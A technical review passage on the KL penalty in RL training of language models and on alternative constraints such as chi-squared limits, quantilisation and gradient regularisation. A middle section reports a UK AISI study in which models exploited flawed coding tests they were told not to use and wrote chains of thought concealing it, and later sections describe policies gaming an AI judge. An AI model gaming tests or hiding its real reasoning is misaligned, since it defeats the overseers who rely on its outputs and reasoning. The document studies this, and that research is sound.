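Most of the evidence so far comes from rewards that estimate how much people will like a text. Reasoning models instead learn largely from a program that checks whether the final answer is correct or whether the code passes its tests. The program doesn't check the wording of the chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, so the reward does nothing to keep that wording readable. Developers nonetheless drop the KL penalty most often in this kind of training.

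### Why developers drop it

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest argument for removing the penalty. A reward model can become inaccurate as the policy moves away from the reference model, and the penalty limits that movement. A rule that compares an answer with the known solution stays accurate however far the policy moves, so the paper sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero.

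This addresses only one of the purposes Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty. Another was to keep the text coherent, and a rule that rewards the right number gives the same score to a clear derivation and a long, muddled one. Rules can also have gaps that let a wrong solution pass.

ByteDance and Tsinghua University removed the KL penalty in *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe they used to train Qwen2.5-32B to solve competition problems in up to 20,480 tokens. They argued that a policy learning to reason at length can diverge significantly from the initial model, so the restriction is unnecessary.

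But a policy that moves far without the penalty may not have needed to. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Its accuracy on a competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If the base model had solved every problem 15.6% of the time, a policy could reach 77.9% with a KL divergence of only 0.96 nats per response, by writing the base model's correct solutions more often. Always solving a harder problem, one that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts, would still take only 6.9 nats. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that this base model already checked and corrected its own work in some responses.

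Besides making correct solutions more likely, real training changes wording, length and style. Even if these changes average only 0.02 nats per token, they add up to 400 nats over a 20,000-token response. With β = 0.05, a penalty on that total would subtract 20 points when a correct answer might earn 1. Even β = 0.001 would subtract 0.4. DeepSeek similarly objects that the usual penalty in PPO accumulates over the response and may therefore discourage long reasoning. So a penalty tuned for short replies can be far too strong for long ones, even if good reasoning doesn't inherently require a large divergence.

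The last reason for removing the penalty is the extra computation and memory it requires, since the reference model has to process every response. A reference model with 32 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes of memory. According to *Magistral* (2025), Mistral removed the penalty from its first reasoning model because the policy diverged substantially anyway under GRPO and the extra computation wasn't justified. The policy may have diverged partly because the pull of GRPO's usual k3 loss levels off as the policy moves away from the reference model. For *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, the developers had only two H100 processors, which could not hold the policy and the reference model in memory together.

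### What the penalty can do when answers are right or wrong

If correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, any policy that always answers correctly earns the maximum reward, however it writes its reasoning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the penalty determines which of these policies is preferred. With the penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct responses. As β approaches zero, wrong responses become very unlikely, and the optimal policy approaches the reference model's distribution over correct responses.

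(The KL divergence from the optimal policy to that limiting distribution is still infinite for every β above zero. The optimal policy gives wrong responses a tiny probability, and the limiting distribution gives them none.)

Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses mix languages, and that mixing helps, so that 20% of the mixed responses are correct, compared with 10% of the others. Mixed responses then make up about 2% of all correct ones, and the optimal policy at a very small β would mix languages in about 2% of its responses. In theory, even a tiny penalty is enough to keep the reasoning roughly as readable as the reference model's correct solutions.

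Actual training may not get there. With a tiny β, a policy can drift by chance from one style to another that earns the same reward, much as the policies trained by GX-Chen and colleagues settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers.

### Who keeps it

DeepSeek has kept a penalty. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it corrected the gradient of GRPO's k3 estimator and began to vary the penalty's strength by subject. It found that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. Most other developers of open reasoning models have removed the penalty, including Xiaomi in *MiMo* (2025) and the Allen Institute for AI in *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the removal as common practice. Lambert adds two examples from 2026, the open Chinese model GLM-5 and TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

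| Model or recipe | Penalty towards a reference model | Reason the developers give |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | β = 0.001 | Balances exploration and stability |
| *DAPO*, 2025 | None | Long reasoning diverges from the initial model |
| *MiMo*, 2025 | None | Lets the policy reach its full potential |
| *Magistral*, 2025 | None | The policy diverges anyway, and the reference model costs computation |
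| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025 | Varies by subject | Subjects benefit from different strengths |
| *Olmo 3*, 2025 | None | Allows less restricted updates |
| *Aryabhata 2*, 2026 | None | Too little memory |
| GLM-5, 2026 | None | Faster improvement |
| TMax, 2026 | None in the final recipe | A small penalty lowered the reward |

Xiaomi and the Allen Institute report that training remained stable without the penalty, and the Allen Institute adds that removing it did not cause overoptimisation. Neither claim is about whether the chain of thought remained readable.

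Sources disagree about whether Kimi, a family of open models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is trained with a KL penalty. Lambert says its recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. *Preliminary investigation* (2026), by Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), names Kimi as a model trained with such a penalty or an essentially equivalent term. The sources may be using different definitions. Lambert says Kimi's recipe does limit how far the policy moves from the version that generated its training samples, which could be called a KL-style term.

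The companies behind the leading closed models don't say whether they train with a KL penalty. Golechha and colleagues point out that early published work on such models used one, but that nobody outside the companies knows whether current training does.

### Mixed languages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known example of defective reasoning text, was trained with a KL penalty. DeepSeek reports that its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes combined English and Chinese.

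The penalty was weak, however. If the reference model would switch to Chinese at a given point once in a thousand attempts, the penalty for always switching there would be only 0.007 points at β = 0.001, even if it covers the whole response. If switching raised the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point, the gain in reward would exceed the penalty. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, so a habit that grew slowly could become part of the reference.

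DeepSeek suspects that the mixing came from the base model's training data, which were mostly Chinese and English. If so, the reference model may not have assigned a very low probability to switching between the two, which would have made the penalty even weaker.

Mistral saw something similar in preliminary experiments, where outputs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in a way it describes as coherent but undesirable for users. Its final recipe has no KL penalty, but that doesn't establish the missing penalty as the cause, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages despite being trained with one. It remains unclear what a much stronger penalty towards a fixed reference model would have done.

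Both companies addressed the problem by rewarding the right language directly. When DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. It then gave an extra 0.1 points if a classifier detected that the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language, compared with 1 point for a correct answer in the required format. Mistral reports that the model then followed the user's language with minimal switching, kept its performance on reasoning tasks, and could reason in languages outside the training set.

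These rewards can still miss small lapses. Fifty foreign words in a 5,000-word chain of thought lower DeepSeek's reward by only 0.01. Mistral's classifier labels the text as a whole, so it may not detect them.

DeepSeek tested its language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward but remained stable with it. Mathematics scores were comparable, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. The experiment is good evidence that a direct reward works, but DeepSeek doesn't give the KL coefficient, so it provides little evidence about the penalty.

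*Think Natively* (2025), a later paper on multilingual reasoning, also uses direct rewards. Its training objective includes a KL term, but adds one reward for language consistency and another for agreement with a chain of thought in English.

### Muddled reasoning

Measuring whether a chain of thought makes sense to a reader is much harder than counting words in the wrong language. Developers mostly mention readability in passing.

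DeepSeek found that R1's output was still sometimes chaotic and hard to read after a first stage of reinforcement learning with both a KL penalty and the language reward. Before training further on that output, it removed chains of thought that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. In a later stage, it lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures had led to incoherent text even with a KL penalty.

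Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua saw gibberish and repeated words in excessively long responses while developing DAPO. They attribute the problem to the way GRPO averages its loss, first over the tokens of each response and then over responses. A token in a 16,000-token response has a sixteenth of the influence of a token in a 1,000-token response. So if a long response is full of gibberish and gets the answer wrong, training does little to discourage each nonsensical token.

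DAPO's remedy was to average over all the tokens at once. This made training more stable and the growth in response length healthier, but it raised the score on a mathematics competition only from 41 to 42. All the changes together raised the score from 30 to 50, but the paper's breakdown of that gain has no entry for removing the KL penalty. DAPO therefore shows that training can work well without the penalty, but not that removing it helped.

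The TMax team compared training with and without the KL penalty. Lambert, who worked on the recipe, reports that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the team set β = 0, which removes the penalty. *PrAg-PO* found a similar trade-off in mathematics. A policy may write nonsense after a collapse, but neither result measures how readable its text is before one.

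Lambert thinks the main danger for such agents is the gap between the policy being trained and the copy that generates its samples, more than drift from the original model. In TMax, the instability grew when an agent took more than 10 turns and was absent when it took fewer than 5. A penalty towards the original model addresses that gap only indirectly. Without the penalty, the KL divergence doesn't necessarily keep rising. Lambert shows a run of OLMo-2-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, in which the divergence rose and then fluctuated over about a million responses.

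I wouldn't conclude from this that the penalty has no effect on readability. Developers who dropped it usually changed several other things too, and the best-documented case of unreadable reasoning used a penalty too weak to be a fair test.

### Reasoning that does not match the answer

Someone who reads the chain of thought can see all of these defects, but not the one that Golechha, Black and Bloom examine in their preliminary study.

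Researchers trained open models on coding problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. The tests had flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem. In the instructions, the researchers told the models about the flaws and asked them not to exploit them. But any program that passed the tests earned a reward, and the models learned to exploit the flaws anyway.

Golechha and colleagues call a chain of thought unfaithful if it doesn't match what the model then does. For example, the model might discuss an ordinary solution and then write code that exploits a flaw. They used a language model to detect such mismatches.

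Adding a KL penalty at β = 0.02 during training, with everything else kept the same, made Olmo-3-32b's reasoning less faithful with each of three random seeds. For Qwen-2.5-32b, which was trained with only one seed per condition, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the total loss.

This is stronger evidence about the penalty itself than the reports of mixed languages, because only the penalty changed.

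### Why the penalty might have this effect

UK AISI suggests that the model learns from the reward to exploit the flaws, and that once it can do so without reasoning about them first, its chain of thought no longer affects the reward. In this explanation, the penalty still pulls the wording of the chain of thought back towards what the reference model would write about a coding problem, which is an earnest attempt to solve it.

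*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes the same effect. When two kinds of response earn the same reward, the penalty favours the one closer to the reference model. It isn't obvious in advance which one is closer. By the chain rule, the KL divergence of a response is the divergence of the reasoning plus that of the code given the reasoning. A model that discusses the exploit diverges in its reasoning, but its code is then more probable under the reference model. A model that discusses an ordinary solution may diverge very little until it writes the code.

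As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model discusses the exploit for 300 tokens at 0.1 nats per token, which adds 30 nats. If it instead writes ordinary reasoning and then exploits the flaw without mentioning it, the code might add 10 nats. At β = 0.02, a penalty on the total would subtract 0.6 points from the first response and 0.2 from the second. The penalty favours unfaithful reasoning here because describing the exploit takes many unusual tokens and carrying it out takes few. If the unmentioned exploit added 40 nats, the penalty would favour the faithful response.

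Measurements by Golechha and colleagues fit this account. The KL divergence of the reasoning was much lower in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in one where they had rewarded faithful reasoning. When they applied the penalty only to the code, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by roughly half.

The remaining half is harder to explain. A penalty on the code alone doesn't directly constrain the wording of the reasoning. If anything, it should favour reasoning that mentions the exploit, because the reference model is more likely to write code that uses the exploit after discussing it. Perhaps the model stopped describing the exploit because it could already use it without doing so, but the study doesn't establish this.

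Golechha and colleagues also consider other explanations. The starting model may already have a strong tendency to write about honest problem-solving. This could explain Qwen's high rate without the penalty, but not Olmo's faithful reasoning without it. The models may also have memorised the exploits, since the same few worked on every problem. But the unpenalised Olmo models could have memorised them too, and they still described what they were doing. The researchers therefore favour the penalty as the explanation, while acknowledging that settling the question would need further experiments.

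It is also unclear which penalty they used. They describe it as similar to the one in GRPO, which normally uses k3 as a loss, but they explain it as subtracting β times the log-ratio from each token's reward. Both forms pull the policy towards the reference model, but with different strength on unusual wording, so it would be worth repeating the comparison with both.

### How far the result generalises

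Golechha and colleagues are cautious about applying the result to how leading models are trained. Their models could exploit three fixed flaws, all easy to use, whereas companies may filter such flaws out of their training problems and start with more faithful models. If exploiting a flaw requires reasoning, the reward should also keep that reasoning in the chain of thought, and the penalty would have less influence. However, in a separate test, three commercial models could almost always find known flaws without writing any reasoning first, so exploits that need no written reasoning may be common.

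Golechha and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty, the obvious remedy, might make a model's reasoning harder for people to read, but they didn't measure this.

They also tried subtracting 0.5 points when the reasoning did not match the code, compared with 4 points for a successful exploit. This made nearly all of the reasoning faithful, though it may have worked partly by teaching the model what satisfies the judge. They are unsure what the side effects would be.

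Another drawback of faithful reasoning in these experiments was a higher rate of misaligned behaviour on separate tests. Models that exploited the flaws and described this faithfully had about three times the rate of misalignment of those with unfaithful reasoning. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model may learn bad behaviour more deeply if it reasons about it explicitly. Hidden exploits are still a problem, because both groups of models had learned to exploit the flaws.

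Some developers avoid rewarding or penalising the chain of thought because they want to use it to see what a model is doing. Golechha and colleagues argue that a KL penalty on chain-of-thought tokens also trains the chain of thought, even if the developer only meant to keep the text readable. They think companies that claim not to train on the chain of thought should say whether they use such a penalty. That seems right, and it would take the companies very little effort.

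### Readable text and truthful text

The KL penalty compares the wording of a chain of thought with what the reference model would have written. It doesn't measure whether the reasoning describes how the model reached its answer. If the reference model usually writes an honest account, staying close to it may keep the trained model's account honest. In the UK AISI experiments, the models had learned to do something the reference model's usual reasoning didn't describe, so keeping their chains of thought close to that reasoning made them misleading.

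Developers can also choose training examples that make reasoning more readable without making it more truthful. Before training R1, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, then used a language model to rewrite more of it in the same way. As a result, R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to use "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek says this style mostly reflects its own design choices and acknowledges that it may lead users to trust the model too much.

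A chain of thought that switches between English, Chinese and Russian is a nuisance for someone who wants help with a maths problem, but it may still be useful to someone who wants to know how the model got its answer, because they can translate it. A fluent English explanation that leaves out the exploit is easier to read, but translation can't recover the missing step.

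## Would a different constraint work better?

Some researchers propose replacing the KL penalty with a different constraint. Their proposals address different failures. For example, a constraint that prevents rare, extreme responses may not help if the reference model already writes badly. Most of the evidence is about reward or accuracy, and very little is about how the text reads.

### Measures that react to large ratios

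KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a policy can make a response enormously more probable for very few nats, as long as it still writes that response rarely. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(policy || reference) = Σ policy(y) × policy(y)/reference(y) − 1

A ratio cap is stricter. It forbids the policy from making any response more than C times as probable as the reference model does.

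The heavy-tailed example from *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows how much the choice of measure matters. The policy moved 0.1% of its responses into a region that the reference model reaches with probability 10^−18. The table lists that policy's scores on four measures, including total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any one event.

| Measure | Value for the heavy-tailed example |
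|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.001 |
| KL divergence | 0.034 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | about 10^12 |
| Largest probability ratio | 10^15 |

A limit on χ² also limits how much reward the policy can gain. Let m be the average reward under the reference model, σ the standard deviation of the reward there, and ratio(y) the policy's probability of y divided by the reference model's. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1,

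gain in average reward = Σ reference(y) × (ratio(y) − 1) × (r(y) − m)

The average of (ratio − 1)² under the reference model is exactly χ², and the average of (r − m)² is σ². The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

gain in average reward ≤ σ × √χ²

In the example σ is 0.87, so a policy with a χ² of 1 can gain at most 0.87 points, whereas a KL divergence of 0.034 nats allowed a gain of about 1,000. The χ² bound requires σ to be finite, which it isn't if the reward exceeds t with probability t^−2 or more. A ratio cap requires only a finite average reward under the reference model. If the reward is non-negative, a policy under a cap of C has an average reward at most C times the reference model's.

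The same inequality also bounds the probability of an event under the policy. If the reward is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, σ² is q(1 − q), so the policy's probability of the event is at most q + √(χ² × q(1 − q)). The next table compares three limits, each just strict enough to guarantee a KL divergence of at most 1 nat.

| Probability under the reference | KL at most 1 nat | χ² at most 1.72 | Ratio at most 2.72 |
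|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 14% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 22,026 | 14% | 0.9% | 0.012% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 0.13% | 0.0003% |
| 1 in a billion | 6% | 0.004% | 0.0000003% |

Total variation distance errs in the other direction. A limit of 0.1 lets a policy replace a tenth of its responses with anything, including text that has zero probability under the reference model. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward, even if the reference model imitates people perfectly. They consider KL divergence the better regulariser because an outcome impossible under the reference model stays impossible at any finite KL divergence.

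### Training with a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that developers should worry about how much a reward model's errors can grow as the policy changes, and that χ² measures this. The reward model learns from responses that the reference model wrote, so its errors are small on similar text. Substituting the error for the reward in the inequality above shows that when the policy writes different text, the average error increases by at most the error's standard deviation times √χ², a guarantee that KL divergence doesn't give.

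χPO changes one line of DPO by adding the ratio itself to the log-ratio of a response. This corresponds to penalising half the χ² divergence plus the KL divergence. The KL term keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation needs, but its weight can be very small.

The optimal policy under this mixed penalty differs much less from the reference policy than the optimal policy under a KL penalty alone. If rewards span 1 point and β = 0.1, the KL penalty allows a response to become up to 22,026 times as probable, while the mixed penalty allows a factor of at most 11. For the nonsense string with a reference probability of 10^−72, an extra 16.6 points of reward were enough to make it half of the optimal policy's output under the KL penalty. With the same β and extra reward, its probability under the mixed penalty would stay below 2 × 10^−70. Responses with equal rewards still keep their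 relative probabilities, so the best theoretical argument for the KL penalty, that it preserves grammar the reward ignores, also applies to the mixed penalty.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO needs a number of human comparisons that grows with 1 + χ² for whichever good policy it has to match. For DPO, the number can grow with the corresponding figure for the worst-covered policy the network could represent. The guarantee has some weak spots:

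- It contains a factor that is exponential in the range of the true reward. For a range of 5 points the factor is e^10, or 22,026.
- The ideal β depends on quantities that nobody can observe.
- The loss still looks only at responses in the data, so on its own it wouldn't stop a policy from moving nearly all its probability to a response nobody rated, as in Rafailov and colleagues' three-response example. The proof excludes such policies by assuming a bound on how far apart the transformed ratios of any two responses can be.

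Response length is a bigger practical problem. KL divergence adds across independent tokens, while 1 + χ² multiplies. In the three-token example from the beginning, χ² is 0.163 for one token and about 3.7 million for a hundred, while the KL divergence of the hundred tokens is 8.5 nats. A χ² limit on whole responses tight enough to exclude rare exploits would therefore also forbid a lot of harmless rewording. It would also forbid useful changes. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always solves it has a χ² of at least 999.

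### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed a ratio cap for a more general kind of agent. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, gives the example of a program that maximises its winnings on the stock market even if this causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantiliser, ranks the options that a trusted policy might choose and draws one at random from the top few per cent, in proportion to how often the trusted policy would choose it.

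A quantiliser that draws from the top 1% of a trusted policy's options never makes an option more than 100 times as probable as it was under that policy. Its KL divergence from the trusted policy is log 100, or 4.6 nats. If the trusted policy causes an average of 0.001 units of damage per decision, the quantiliser causes at most 0.1, however badly the ranking misjudges damage. A KL limit of 4.6 nats doesn't guarantee this, because the damage might be concentrated in very rare, very harmful options, whose probability could rise by much more than a factor of 100.

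Best-of-n has a similar property, since it never makes a response more than n times as probable as the reference model does. Best-of-60,000 therefore practically never produces a nonsense string with a reference probability of 10^−72, whereas a trained policy with the same KL divergence could write that string in about 6% of its responses.

The cap limits harm but doesn't guarantee improvement. If the reference model does something foolish in 1% of its responses and the reward ranks those responses highest, a 1% quantiliser does it every time. Quantilisation is also the threshold rule that Kwa and colleagues analysed, so sufficiently heavy-tailed errors can remove all of its benefit. A cap that applies to each message separately also weakens quickly over a conversation, because a factor of 100 per message becomes a factor of 10^20 over ten messages.

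A cruder constraint depends only on which tokens the policy uses. *(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a 124-million-parameter model to combine three or four numbers into a target value. With a learned reward model, the KL penalty was either too strong for the policy to learn or too weak to stop its accuracy from falling. The researchers then replaced the reward with −40 whenever a response contained a token outside the reference model's 95% nucleus, the set of tokens that nucleus sampling keeps. Accuracy rose for about 2,500 steps before dropping below its starting level. Without either constraint, accuracy quickly fell to zero.

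This rule would exclude much gibberish, but it would allow loops, because once a loop is under way, its next token is nearly always in the nucleus. It could also exclude ordinary text. If 5% of the probability lay outside the nucleus at every position, 99.4% of the reference model's own 100-token samples would break the rule. Arithmetic solutions are short and predictable enough to avoid this problem.

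### Limiting the states an agent reaches

Small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy chooses insulin doses, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the original policy's doses, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

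They therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations and actions that occur while it runs, with later steps counting for less. Constraining it limits both how the policy chooses each dose and how often the patient has dangerous glucose levels.

Their main theorem follows from the inequality above. Suppose the proxy reward has correlation r with the true reward under the original policy, and measure both in standard deviations. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an unrelated error. A new policy can raise the average of that error by at most √χ², so

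gain in true reward ≥ [ gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ] / r

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the subtracted term is 0.6. A policy that gains 0.9 on the proxy must then gain at least 0.375 in true reward, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any true gain for a policy that gains 0.5. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which extends this framework, notes that the penalty should be stronger when the correlation is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, almost none of the penalties on action choices alone can give such a guarantee.

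They tested the idea in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs for three of them. In the chatbot setting, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward.

| Constraint | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| None | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
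| χ² on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −48.9 | −11.73 | same as on actions |
| χ² on occupancy | −47.6 | −11.17 | same as on actions |

For glucose, moving the constraint from actions to occupancy made a very large difference, and replacing KL with χ² made a small one. The chatbot writes a single reply, so constraining actions is equivalent to constraining occupancy, and only the choice of divergence can make a difference. χ² was ahead by 0.13 points, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the result only weakly supports the paper's advice to replace the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, which a developer normally can't measure so easily.

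They touch on naturalness with sample text for a prompt about why whales migrate. It illustrates that a policy trained with a KL constraint may write nonsense where a χ² constraint would keep it closer to the original model. One prompt can't show how often this happens.

For conversations and tool use, the benefit of limiting the KL divergence between occupancy measures depends on what counts as a situation. This divergence can never exceed the total KL divergence of the actions, so a limit of the same number of nats is looser. Its advantage is that it can leave out differences that don't matter. When the situation is a glucose level, many sequences of doses lead to the same one. But when it is the entire text so far, every change of wording creates a new situation. Avoiding this would require a summary that leaves out wording but still shows that a teacher has ignored a student for the whole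 lesson. Training also becomes more complicated, because a second network has to estimate the occupancy ratio by learning to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

### An imitator that asks for help

None of these measures helps if the reference model gives too much probability to things people would never do. Cohen and colleagues propose changing how the reference model makes predictions.

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its hypotheses about the people it imitates. Their pessimistic imitator keeps only the hypotheses that are still reasonably credible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two hypotheses remain:

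| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask a person | | | 0.3 |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 0.7, so the imitator asks a person for help with probability 0.3. One credible hypothesis that people would never choose C is enough to stop the imitator from choosing it. The construction in Cohen and colleagues' theorem about new situations therefore doesn't work here, because it relied on the imitator giving some weight to every hypothesis that past data couldn't rule out.

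For any chosen δ, a low enough credibility threshold keeps the true description of the people among the credible hypotheses forever, with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would, so a policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its KL divergence from the people. A limit of 10 nats on its divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the people to 10 nats.

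That still leaves 10 nats, which is enough for a policy to always do something that people do once in 22,026 attempts. The imitator removes the difference between people and the reference model, but it doesn't tighten the event bound.

The imitator also needs people available to answer its requests. These requests become rarer, in the sense that the sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities is finite. If it asked with probability 1/√t at step t, it would meet this condition but still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the design may limit how far an agent can surpass people.

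Nobody can run the imitator as defined, because it has to consider every hypothesis in an enormous class. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might miss the same thing. There are no experiments yet.

### Moving the reference model

A fixed reference model can hold back a policy that has improved. Ackermann and colleagues tested resets, which replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a large reward model to judge the summaries. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 54.1% to 70.2% for a model with half a billion parameters, from 62.2% to 78.1% for one with 1 billion, and from 68.5% to 76.4% for one with 2.8 billion. For a fourth model,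 the win rate stayed about the same (82.5% and 82.0%). Resets made little difference to DPO.

In practice, no value of β matched the resets. At the same KL divergence from the original model, the policies with resets had higher scores from the judge, whereas changing β made no difference in Gao and colleagues' experiment. In theory, resets should be no better than a weaker penalty, because the optimal policy after i periods is the one that a penalty towards the original model would give with β divided by i. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to the training that continues in each period after the reward levels off. This training moves the policy to a region where small changes to its weights affect the reward less and where the reward model is more accurate.

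Resets have an obvious drawback for naturalness, because each one makes any strange behavior the policy has learned part of the new reference model. Suppose the policy may move only 1 nat from each reference model. An event with a probability of one in a billion can reach 6% by the first reset, 58% by the second, and 100% by the third. The logged KL divergence would never exceed 1 nat, although the policy would be at least 20.7 nats from the original model.

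A moving average does something similar continuously. Zhang and Ba update the reference model's weights after every training step:

new reference = η × old reference + (1 − η) × policy

The penalty's pull towards a fixed reference model grows as the policy moves away, until it balances the push from the reward. If the reference is a moving average instead, it follows the policy, so the policy slows down but doesn't stop. Zhang and Ba's equations imply that under a steady push, the policy keeps moving at a fraction (1 − η)/(1 − η + αβλ) of its unpenalised speed, where α is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the KL divergence responds to a change in the direction of the push. With η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.09, the fraction is one tenth. If αβλ exceeds 1 + η, training becomes unstable.

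A moving-average reference therefore limits how fast the model changes, which may be what long reasoning runs need. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that the model answered with a search engine, Zhang and Ba's full method raised the score from 12.8% to 34.7%, though that method also includes their corrected estimator. Limiting the rate of change gives no lasting protection to the original model's way of writing.

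### Improving the reward instead

In training on human preferences, the penalty mainly compensates for a faulty reward model, so one could try to repair that model instead. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. For each prompt, their method samples several responses and finds the one with the highest score. It then adjusts the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a reference response while still predicting the human preferences in the data, so scores fall most where the data don't support them.

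On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the adjusted reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the original. Xu and colleagues then trained a policy by PPO with no KL penalty. It ended at a high KL divergence but still did about as well as DPO and χPO, or better. On film reviews, where they knew the true reward, it clearly beat the other methods. So a large KL divergence needn't mean poor quality if the reward model is hard to exploit.

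The sampled responses all come from the reference model, so the adjustment barely trains the reward model on nonsense that the reference model would never produce. A PPO policy without a penalty can still find such nonsense. That didn't ruin the results here, but it could with a reward model that makes worse errors when scoring such text.

Gradient regularisation instead penalises the squared size of the reward's gradient. This steers the policy away from sharp peaks, where a slight change in the weights would lose a lot of reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that such peaks are often errors in the reward. On a set of general instructions, their 3-billion-parameter policy beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with no constraint. For two smaller models, the advantage over the KL penalty was under two percentage points. GPT-4.1-Nano,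 a small OpenAI model, supplied both the training preferences and the final judgements.

They also trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They used either a rule or a small language model to judge whether each answer was correct. The table gives true accuracy on new problems for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
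|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No constraint | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the judge and no constraint, the policy learned to write excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised its score while its answers got worse. The KL penalty helped against this unnatural text, especially in the larger model. With the rule, there was no judge to exploit, and the penalty lowered accuracy.

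Gradient regularisation adds little computing time. In one set-up it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. It also needs no reference model in memory. Its theoretical basis is weaker, because the proof assumes continuous actions and language models choose between separate tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method may favour a broad region where the reward is wrong throughout. Many fluent defects could be of this kind. A reward model that gives high scores to long answers or copied sentences does so for thousands of slightly different versions, so the peak in reward is broad.

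### Rewarding natural text directly

Developers who want natural text could measure naturalness and add the score to the reward. The less closely the measure matches what readers want, the more likely training is to raise the score without improving the text.

Likelihood under a language model would be a poor constraint, because it would favour loops like those in GPT-2's greedy text. A language model that judges fluency would be more flexible, but the brackets and HTML tags show how a policy can exploit a judge, and the policy would then have two imperfect judges to exploit instead of one.

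DeepSeek's reward for keeping to the target language is much harder to game in a harmful way. A policy could reduce the share of words in the wrong language by writing a longer chain of thought, but the most direct way to earn the reward is to write in the right language, which is what the developers wanted. However, the reward doesn't make the reasoning clear or honest.

Even a measure without loopholes can distort training if it is easy to satisfy. In the GSM8K runs with a rule-based reward, Ackermann and colleagues rewarded correct formatting as well as correct answers, and neither reward was exploitable by itself. Without a constraint, the smaller model focused too much on formatting, which hurt its accuracy. Gradient regularisation improved its accuracy but made its formatting slightly worse. A fluency reward could have the same effect as the formatting reward, because a policy can often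 improve its wording faster than its reasoning.

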